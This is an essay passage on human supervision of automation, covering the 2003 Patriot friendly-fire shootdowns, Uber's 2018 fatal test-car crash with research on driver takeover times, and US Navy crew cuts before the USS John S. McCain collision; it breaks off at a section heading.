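A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station staffed by an officer and an assistant. It normally reports to a battalion command centre. In 2003, Patriot's software classified each object on the radar by comparing its flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria. One criterion was whether the object answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query to which friendly aircraft should reply automatically. This was rule-based automation rather than machine learning,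 because engineers had written the criteria in advance instead of having the software learn them from examples.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, which puts a human in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His main complaint about automatic mode was that it was nearly all-or-nothing and gave crews few chances to influence what the software did next.

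Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War they needed it against ballistic missiles, because those engagements are too fast and complex for a person to direct step by step. Patriot's apparent success in that war made the Army much more willing to rely on automatic mode.

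### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry, reports that a symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply. The object met all the criteria for a hostile missile, the rules of engagement allowed the battery to defend itself, and the crew fired. The pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams, died instantly.

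The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, so its figure deserves more weight, though the two figures may be measured from different moments. There is also some doubt about what the crew had to decide. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, reported that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, while the board wrote that the crew launched the missile. If Breaking Defense is right, the crew had to decide whether to stop a launch, not whether to order one.

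Much had gone wrong before that minute. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land fit them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground forces during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), so any symbol for one on a Patriot screen was a false alarm.

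The Tornado's IFF had a fault that the airmen did not know about, most likely a power failure of a kind that set off no cockpit warning. The battery could send the encrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes would have helped only if the Tornado's equipment could still answer that query. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of air traffic.

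The board described the crew as fully trained, but their training had covered generic threats, not those specific to Iraq, and had not taught them how to recognise a false alarm. It had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US military's investigators found no negligence, since the crew had followed existing procedures and rules.

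### The F/A-18

Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone switched it back to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala. According to US Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported his jet as an incoming missile, and the command centre marked it as one. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was the target. The operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, and White was killed.

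The batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they used the same kind of radar and software and could easily make the same mistake. Each report also made the next more believable.

Hawley describes the launch as a misunderstanding. The officer directing the battle from the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The officer either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were still in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. In this account, radar interference had produced a false missile track. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the target's predicted position and found White's jet. Central Command instead concluded that operators had mistaken the jet for a missile.

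The difference may be impossible to settle. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with one of the battalion's batteries, and much of his account of the night rests on unnamed Army sources. They said the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. The crew could have pressed one tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

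A battery about 100 miles to the south had more time. Its screen also showed the F/A-18 flying with White's as a missile, and its officers had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, fifteen ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot down White. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers held back because they no longer trusted the display. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that crews with the same equipment could avoid the mistake if they had either more time or a reason to doubt what they saw.

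### Drill and judgement

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who then ran the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In both shootdowns, however, the crews saw the symbols and acted on them fast, so neither looks like a simple lapse of attention. The crews did not question the symbols, which Hawley's team attributed to automation bias.

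Hawley put less blame on the crews, who had done what the Army trained them to do, than on the training itself. In Hawley's account, the Army taught air battles much as it taught packing up and moving the equipment, as routines to perform correctly, and crews that performed them well counted as ready for combat. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". After 1991 the Army had also cut training and put less experienced people in the crews.

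Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for these errors, but no test established whether they could, and the training courses barely covered the weakness.

Hawley wants crews to have expertise, by which he means the ability to think critically about an unfamiliar situation using broad technical and tactical knowledge. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he writes that expertise takes suitable job experience, mentoring by experts and "deliberate practice", which is training on difficult cases that stretch the trainee. Research suggests that reaching even a journeyman's level takes several years of full-time work. The Army's routine transfers make it hard to keep people in one position for that long. Hawley argues that without such expertise, a crew adds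 so little that the system is in effect fully automated.

Yet by 2017 Hawley was no longer sure what training would be adequate for this job, and he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. That weakens the case for training as a complete remedy. Better training can help a crew judge a doubtful track, but it cannot replace a missing radio link or give the crew much more time. Hawley's evidence is also retrospective, and he had a stake in it because he had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode. His team's trial of expertise-focused training with an operational unit went well, but it does not show how many friendly aircraft longer training would save.

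Hawley is not against automatic firing either. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on approving every shot could be overwhelmed.

### Was the equipment mainly to blame?

There is a strong case that it was. The RAF board concluded that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado's destruction, regardless of the crew's training. False missile tracks had troubled Patriot units for weeks before White's death. In Kuwait, Riggs saw soldiers watching an apparent incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army document recorded that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

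The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, also put equipment first. It found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Its second concern was the lack of a shared picture of the sky. Air defence systems did not exchange and match their tracks as planners had assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Its third was Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training to trust it. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the crews faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

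The classification had to be extraordinarily accurate because, when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low error rate can make a large share of alarms false. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, yet those two made up 18% of the US crews' engagements. Each flight could also pass several of the roughly 60 Patriot units, which gave the software millions of chances to make a mistake.

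But unready crews may have been a cause as well as bad equipment. In the earlier formula, equipment faults raise *p* and unreadiness raises *q*. Each shootdown required both a machine error and a crew that failed to correct it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no IFF reply and a poor view of the airspace, so even an expert might have fired. The equipment and the missing information explain more of that case than the drills do. White's death fits Hawley's argument better, at least on Hawley's version of events, because an officer who knew what "ready" meant in automatic mode could have prevented the launch without repairing anything.

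The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the IFF and the shared picture and giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It did not regard the automation as a failure overall. Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, eight successfully and the ninth probably so, and none of those missiles did any damage.

### What changed afterwards

The Air Force first responded to White's death by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that approval, so Hawley considered Patriot effectively out of the fight, and it was lucky that Iraq fired no more of them. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

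The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement and avoids the drawbacks of keeping launchers on standby. The Army also changed the chain of command to add checks on firing decisions. Instructors now use scenarios like those of 2003 and teach crews how to question a classification, but as of 2017 the courses were not much longer. In a 2006 test of upgraded software, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still far too common. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester concluded from a later test that Patriot needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check with controllers after every take-off.

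The problem extends beyond Patriot and the Army. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship had operated with its carrier group for only seven of the previous 45 days and that, by one account, its identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. The Navy cited misidentification under pressure, poor data links and identification, and a watch team that failed to catch the error in time, rather than a single hardware fault.

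### Approving targets that an AI proposes

The same dispute now concerns AI systems that recommend targets for a person to approve. In a March 2026 opinion piece for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the US Digital Service, argues that a person whose only function is to approve a machine's actions is a design failure rather than a safeguard. Like Bainbridge, he expects the person's attention and skills to fade. He thinks the resulting appearance of oversight is worse than no oversight, because it creates false confidence. His main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s that stopped so often with meaningless error messages that its operators got used to pressing a key to proceed. Six patients received overdoses, and three of them died.

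Dickerson's warning applies well to crews taught to trust the machine, but "worse than none" goes too far as a general rule. The Patriot officers who waited to check the flight data probably saved a pilot. They had time, a second source of information and a willingness to refuse, all of which a mere approver lacks.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats an AI weapon's opacity and its failures in unusual situations as design problems rather than operator problems. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the military fields a system, and therefore recommends certification before the government awards a contract. The Patriot case partly supports this view, since the broad criteria and the all-or-nothing automatic mode were design choices. But Weapon Safe came two decades after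 the system entered service, and the missing radio equipment had nothing to do with the design.

After the Tornado's loss, investigators could identify the rule that was too broad. Machine learning would make the reviewer's job harder, because a model that has learned from examples may have no such rule to inspect. Certifiers would have to rely more on trials, but Hawley found that the Army's Patriot trials treated soldiers' performance as secondary and often used poorly prepared crews. A certificate based on such trials would be little evidence that the people approving targets could spot a bad one.

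## The Uber test car crash of 2018 and the problem of taking over

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system, and its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. Unlike the Patriot crews, who had to question an alarm, Vasquez had to notice a hazard that set off no alarm until a fifth of a second before impact. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

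### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes on a mapped test route and was travelling at about 44 mph. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
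| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
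| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it; braking withheld |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; alert sounds and gradual slowing begins |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although operators routinely encountered jaywalkers and Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

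The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g). For such emergencies Uber had programmed a one-second pause called "action suppression", because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision completely. Hard braking could no longer do that, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

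The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which overstates the system's performance, but closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

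Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She had put it at the bottom of the centre console, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time.

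### One operator instead of two

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other, called the event tagger, monitored the car's path and noted anything unusual, with a laptop at hand. In September and October 2017, Uber installed a tablet that made tagging simpler, and it gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. The company said this allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

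The NTSB pointed out that a second person could also spot a hazard, and that the tagger's presence reminded drivers of their duties. Few people would watch television for 39 minutes with a colleague in the next seat. Uber may not have seen the change as removing a safeguard, since the tagger's official job was to take notes. The change also gave the remaining operator an official reason to look away from the road, because tagging meant touching the tablet.

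Poor training does not explain the crash. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks and included closed-track exercises that used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for jaywalkers. Vasquez had since completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber banned phones and told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

But Uber seldom checked whether operators followed these rules. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely watched the video unless somebody had reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Vasquez had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos.

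The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. The NTSB attributed these failings to Uber's poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

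### After the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. The old limit was ten hours of driving.

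Engineers removed the one-second pause, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. If the simulation is accurate, better software would have prevented her death even with Vasquez looking at her phone.

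Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). ABC15 reported that the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. In Rahwan's terms, Vasquez failed to catch the system's error and then had to answer for the harm.

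### Would a ready operator have prevented the death?

If being ready means watching the road, a ready operator would probably have prevented the crash. Street lights lit the path of the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, and nothing blocked the view. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the point of collision, just as she entered the lane next to the car's. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped in time.

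That figure looks low. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the car's stopping time, 2.1 seconds, from the time to impact, but a braking car travels less far in that time than one at constant speed. A calculation based on distances gives the driver about 2.6 seconds to start braking. Braking later than that might still have made the impact less severe or given Herzberg time to get out of the way.

An attentive operator would also have had to judge that the car was not going to brake by itself. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. The tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, so Vasquez could not have learned from it that the software was misclassifying Herzberg. Someone who saw Herzberg in the next lane might reasonably have waited for the car to slow down, while it traveled about 65 feet each second.

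There is also a strong case that the job itself made it hard to stay attentive. The NTSB wrote that "humans are very poor at this task" of monitoring automation for failures, and cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Uber's operators seldom saw a serious one. Its test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job would be, according to Streetsblog USA.

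Research on vigilance mostly concerns people who are trying to pay attention, so it explains a wandering mind better than it explains Vasquez's choice to watch a television show. She put her phone in the console before the car left the garage. Still, a tedious job makes that choice more tempting, and occasional checks caught 18 offenders, which suggests that she was far from alone.

The NTSB's conclusion about an attentive operator therefore holds for that night, but Uber should have expected that some operators across its fleet would not be watching. If a hazard had arisen at a random moment in Vasquez's drive, there was about a one-in-three chance that she was looking down. Short glances might have added little risk, but a *q* (the chance that the operator fails to correct an error) anywhere near a third is far too high for an experimental car. Uber could have lowered it by adding a second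 person and a camera that somebody monitored, as it later did. Neither measure would make a person a perfect monitor, so Uber should also have left the emergency braking on.

### How quickly drivers take over

Whether two or three seconds is enough depends on how fast people can take back control. Researchers have measured this mostly in driving simulators. In a typical experiment, the simulated car drives itself while the participant watches the road or does something else, such as reading. Then the car uses a sound, a vibration or a message to signal that the participant must take over, perhaps because two crashed cars block the lane ahead.

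Takeover time runs from the request to take over, or from the start of the hazard if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Many studies count the driver as steering once the wheel has turned two degrees, and as braking once the pedal is a tenth of the way down. The time budget is how long the driver has before the automation reaches its limit, which in many experiments is a collision.

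Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These reported 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Some studies compared two conditions directly, which gives better evidence of cause:

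| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second faster |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 seconds slower |

Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time, but a slow takeover is not necessarily a bad one, since they may check their mirrors or adjust their position first. The effect of practice is more worrying, because a single earlier takeover made people a second faster, and most of the experiments tested the same people in several conditions. A driver who has not had to take over in a year is likely to be slower than those averages, which fits Bainbridge's prediction about reliable automation.

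In simulator studies where drivers had to monitor the road, as Vasquez did, they took an average of 2.14 seconds to take over. That falls within the 1.9 to 2.6 seconds available after the bend in Tempe, so it is uncertain whether a typical attentive driver would have stopped completely. Data from real cars make a complete stop seem more likely. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Many of those drivers were probably professional test drivers, who are a better comparison for Vasquez than simulator volunteers.

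As with reactor crews, the slowest drivers matter more than the average. The reported averages exclude participants who never reacted, and nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Zhang and colleagues say their results cannot show what time budget would be safe. They found that conditions with slower averages also had a wider spread of times (a correlation of 0.82), so holding a phone probably delays the slowest drivers by more than the average of 1.33 seconds.

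### A quick hand and a slow understanding

Vasquez's takeover shows that a fast reaction can mean little. She turned the wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert sounded, faster than any average in the meta-analysis. She was presumably reacting to seeing Herzberg a second earlier, but even a one-second reaction would be an excellent result in a simulator.

Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, distinguish between getting physically ready to drive and taking conscious control. The time people need to get their hands back on the wheel varies little across situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. The time they need to decide what to do depends much more on the traffic. In one experiment they cite, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

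Liang and colleagues therefore end takeover time at the driver's first conscious input. In practice, researchers usually detect that input with the same thresholds of two degrees of steering or 10% of pedal travel. A startled driver can turn the wheel two degrees without knowing what is in the next lane, so these thresholds do not fully distinguish conscious input from reflex.

Better evidence comes from testing what drivers know and how well they drive after taking over. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and others, drivers given seven seconds to take over did so in 2.89 seconds on average, but their awareness of the situation was still low. Other studies in the meta-analysis found that drivers under time pressure reacted fast and then braked or steered dangerously hard. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulator study,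 measures reaction time separately from takeover quality, which it assesses using drivers' own ratings and objective data. It relates these measures to drivers' situation awareness and spare mental capacity.

A time budget therefore has to cover the seconds after the driver's first input too. Liang and colleagues compared experiments in which the recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, these allowed 2.65 seconds for the takeover and another 6 seconds for the driver to deal with whatever had prompted it. More time is not always better, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

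### Monitoring the driver

Because drivers and roads differ so much, Liang and colleagues propose replacing fixed time budgets with adaptive ones. The car would predict how long the driver needs to take over in the current traffic, add a buffer and issue the request that far in advance. A driver holding a phone on a busy motorway would get more warning than one watching an empty road.

That requires the car to monitor the driver. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals are well tested, but they detect little when the driver is using neither. Cameras can track where the driver is looking, which strongly predicts whether the driver will respond late. The review calls measures of visual attention "consistently validated and deployment-ready" in one passage, but a table in the same review rates them as only "emerging" and warns of problems with poor light and blocked views. Heart-rate monitors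 and other wearable devices might reveal a driver's mental state, but movement and other interference disturb their readings.

A camera linked to an alarm could have detected that Vasquez was looking down, but it would have more difficulty detecting that a driver facing the road was thinking about something else. An adaptive budget also cannot help when the car does not predict its own failure. Uber's software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds ahead, less than half the average takeover time. For failures like that, the driver must already be watching or the car must brake by itself. Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion about industrial failures that unfold within seconds.

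### The ten seconds in international rules

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, a form of conditional automation. The driver may do other things while the car drives, but must take over on request. According to the text reproduced by MarkLines, the car must be able to stop by itself if the driver does not respond. Except after a severe failure, the regulation gives the driver at least ten seconds after the request before the car begins to stop.

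Ten seconds is nearly four times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. It is also slightly longer than the 8.65-second average implied by the recommended budgets (2.65 plus 6), but recommendations from some experiments were for 15 seconds. Ten seconds is therefore reasonable for a typical driver but tight for a slow driver in heavy traffic.

But missing the regulation's ten-second limit has different consequences from missing a simulator's time budget. In many experiments, a driver who takes over too late crashes. Under the regulation, the car keeps driving and responding to hazards for the ten seconds and then starts to stop, so a driver who needs twelve seconds should not hit anything. Uber's test car, by contrast, relied on its operator as the backup. Stopping on a motorway is also dangerous, and more so since 2022, when an amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022)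 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. At that speed a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking or head movements. This check can detect a sleeping driver, but it may miss one who is absorbed in a phone, because that driver still blinks. When the car issues a request to take over, its built-in screens must stop showing anything unrelated to driving. This rule doesn't cover the driver's own phone, although handheld devices caused one of the largest delays in the experiments.

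In June 2026 the same UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed them in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but warned regulators not to underestimate the demands on users who must supervise such systems. Those demands are greatest in cars with driver assistance, which steer and brake but do not take over the driving task. Under the separate UN rules for these cars, published on EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible and may have to correct an error without warning.

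## The US Navy's smaller crews and the USS John S. McCain collision

Uber gave one person the work of two in its test cars. The US Navy had begun combining jobs on its warships in 2001, expecting technology and new working practices to make up for having fewer sailors. In August 2017 one of its destroyers, the USS John S. McCain, turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and the collision killed ten of the crew. The evidence points mainly to sailors who did not know their equipment and to controls that were easy to misuse, rather than to the smaller crews.

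### How the Navy cut its crews

The Navy adopted smaller crews under a policy it called "optimal manning", which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies, described in *Military Readiness* (2010). In October 2001 the Navy began trials on one cruiser and one destroyer to see which tasks at sea it could drop or combine. It stopped posting lookouts on the left and right sides of the ship in typical conditions and merged several watch stations into one. In 2004 it applied the results to its other cruisers and destroyers.

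Those cuts had some analysis behind them, but others did not. The Navy calculates how many sailors a ship needs from the ship's workload and the hours each sailor has for work. In 2002 it raised the standard working week from 67 to 70 hours, which by itself lowers the calculated crew by about 4%. It also halved the allowance for setting up and clearing away, and cut a productivity allowance from 20% to between 2% and 8%. Officials told GAO that they had changed these standards to bring the calculated requirement down to the number of positions already authorised. They cited a study supporting a longer week, but it covered a single ship and included a warning against applying its results to others.

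Between 2001 and 2009 the average enlisted crew fell from 290 to 240 on destroyers and from 342 to 291 on cruisers.

The Navy also cut classroom training in the same years. In 2003 it replaced a six-month course for new officers with computer discs to study aboard ship, which saved about $50 million a year. Leaders on the 11 ships that GAO visited said that people trained by computer needed more teaching on the job, and that the smaller crews had fewer people to teach them. One officer compared the computer training to learning car repair from the internet without touching a car. However, in a single test, engineering students on a new, partly computer-based course retained more than students on the old one. The Navy did not test them again at sea.

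### The Littoral Combat Ship

The Navy took crew reductions further with the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters. Geoff Fein of the trade publication Defense Daily reported that the Navy planned a crew of only 40 for an early one, the USS Independence. The commander of one of the ship's two crews expected the workload to be "very demanding" and counted on the other crew for relief.

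By 2016 the littoral combat ship's core crew was 50. A review that year raised it to 70, or 93 with the aviation detachment, according to Defense News (2016). Part of the increase came from including specialists for the ship's mission, such as hunting mines, whom the Navy had previously counted separately. *Navy commissions the USS Cleveland, the last littoral combat ship* (Slayton, 2026) gives a crew of roughly 90 for the final ship.

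The number aboard also understates how many people each ship needed. Under the 2016 plan, most ships would have two crews that swapped every four to five months, which makes 140 sailors per ship before counting anyone ashore (USNI News, 2016). Travelling maintenance teams also did some of the work. An officer told Navy Times (2023) that the Navy could not have kept the USS Charleston deployed for 26 months without them. By 2023, the Navy had moved to a single crew per ship on the Freedom class, one of the two designs, and that crew did 75% of the maintenance.

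The Littoral Combat Ship programme had problems besides crew size. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Commissions its Very Last Littoral Combat Ship* (2026) lists a faulty gearbox and a sonar that never worked well enough to keep among the Freedom class's problems, along with high crew workload and costly contractor maintenance.

### What the auditors found across the fleet

In 2010 the Navy concluded that optimal manning had harmed the readiness of its ships, and it began to increase crew sizes again. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that personnel spending had fallen for most classes of ship, but that rising maintenance costs had offset the savings.

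The cost figures do not prove that the smaller crews caused the extra maintenance. Navy officials also blamed longer deployments, and GAO did not separate the causes. Maintenance costs kept rising for most ship classes after the Navy partly restored the crews. Something else may have been raising costs, or the Navy may have been catching up on years of postponed repairs.

The evidence of overwork is firmer. A Navy study cited in GAO's *Right-Sizing Navy Ship Crews* (2017) found that sailors worked up to 20 hours a week more than they were supposed to, not counting training and some other duties. When calculating crew sizes, the Navy also left out work in port, where crews repair and guard the ship while many colleagues are on leave or taking courses.

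GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) surveyed officers who had recently stood watch in charge of navigation, weapons or engines. It estimated that 14% had slept at least seven hours a day on their last deployment, the minimum the Navy recommended, and 67% had slept five hours or less. The estimates are based on responses from 143 officers and have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. Only 41% of those sampled gave usable answers, so the results may over-represent tired officers, or under-represent them if they were too busy to reply. A separate Navy survey, which had more than 10,000 responses but did not use a random sample, found an average of 5.4 hours of sleep.

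Most of the officers were already on watch schedules designed to let them sleep at the same time every day. These schedules had not helped much because the work still had to get done.

About 61% of the officers said a shortage of sailors was a moderate or great obstacle to their crews getting enough rest, and about 58% said the same of a shortage of qualified sailors. A ship can have both problems. Task & Purpose reports a case from a later GAO review in which a ship's electronics division had shrunk from 28 people to 11, only eight of whom were fully qualified to do maintenance.

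The shortages grew after the Navy abandoned optimal manning. GAO compared the number of enlisted sailors aboard with the number needed according to the Navy's own workload studies, and found that the average gap had widened from 8% in October 2016 to 15% in September 2020. The Navy had measured the gap against funded positions, which made it look smaller. In November 2023 the fleet needed 84,379 enlisted sailors and had 70,705 aboard, or 16% too few, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). In a survey for the same review, GAO found that 63% of executive officers, who are second-in-command on their ships, had at least moderate difficulty completing repairs at sea with the sailors they had.

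It is harder to establish whether the shortages made ships less safe. In its 2010 review, GAO counted the accidents on cruisers and destroyers that involved serious injury or at least $200,000 in damage. It found one in 2001, seven in 2006, three in 2008 and seven in 2009, and saw no definite trend. Inspectors judged one of the 59 ships they examined from 2003 to 2007 unfit for sustained combat, then six of 26 in the next two years. GAO thought these numbers were too small to show a trend. Chance alone would rarely produce so large an increase, but older equipment could explain it just as well as smaller crews. The earlier results may also have overstated the ships' condition, because crews were borrowing people from other ships to prepare for inspections.

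### Three minutes in the Singapore Strait

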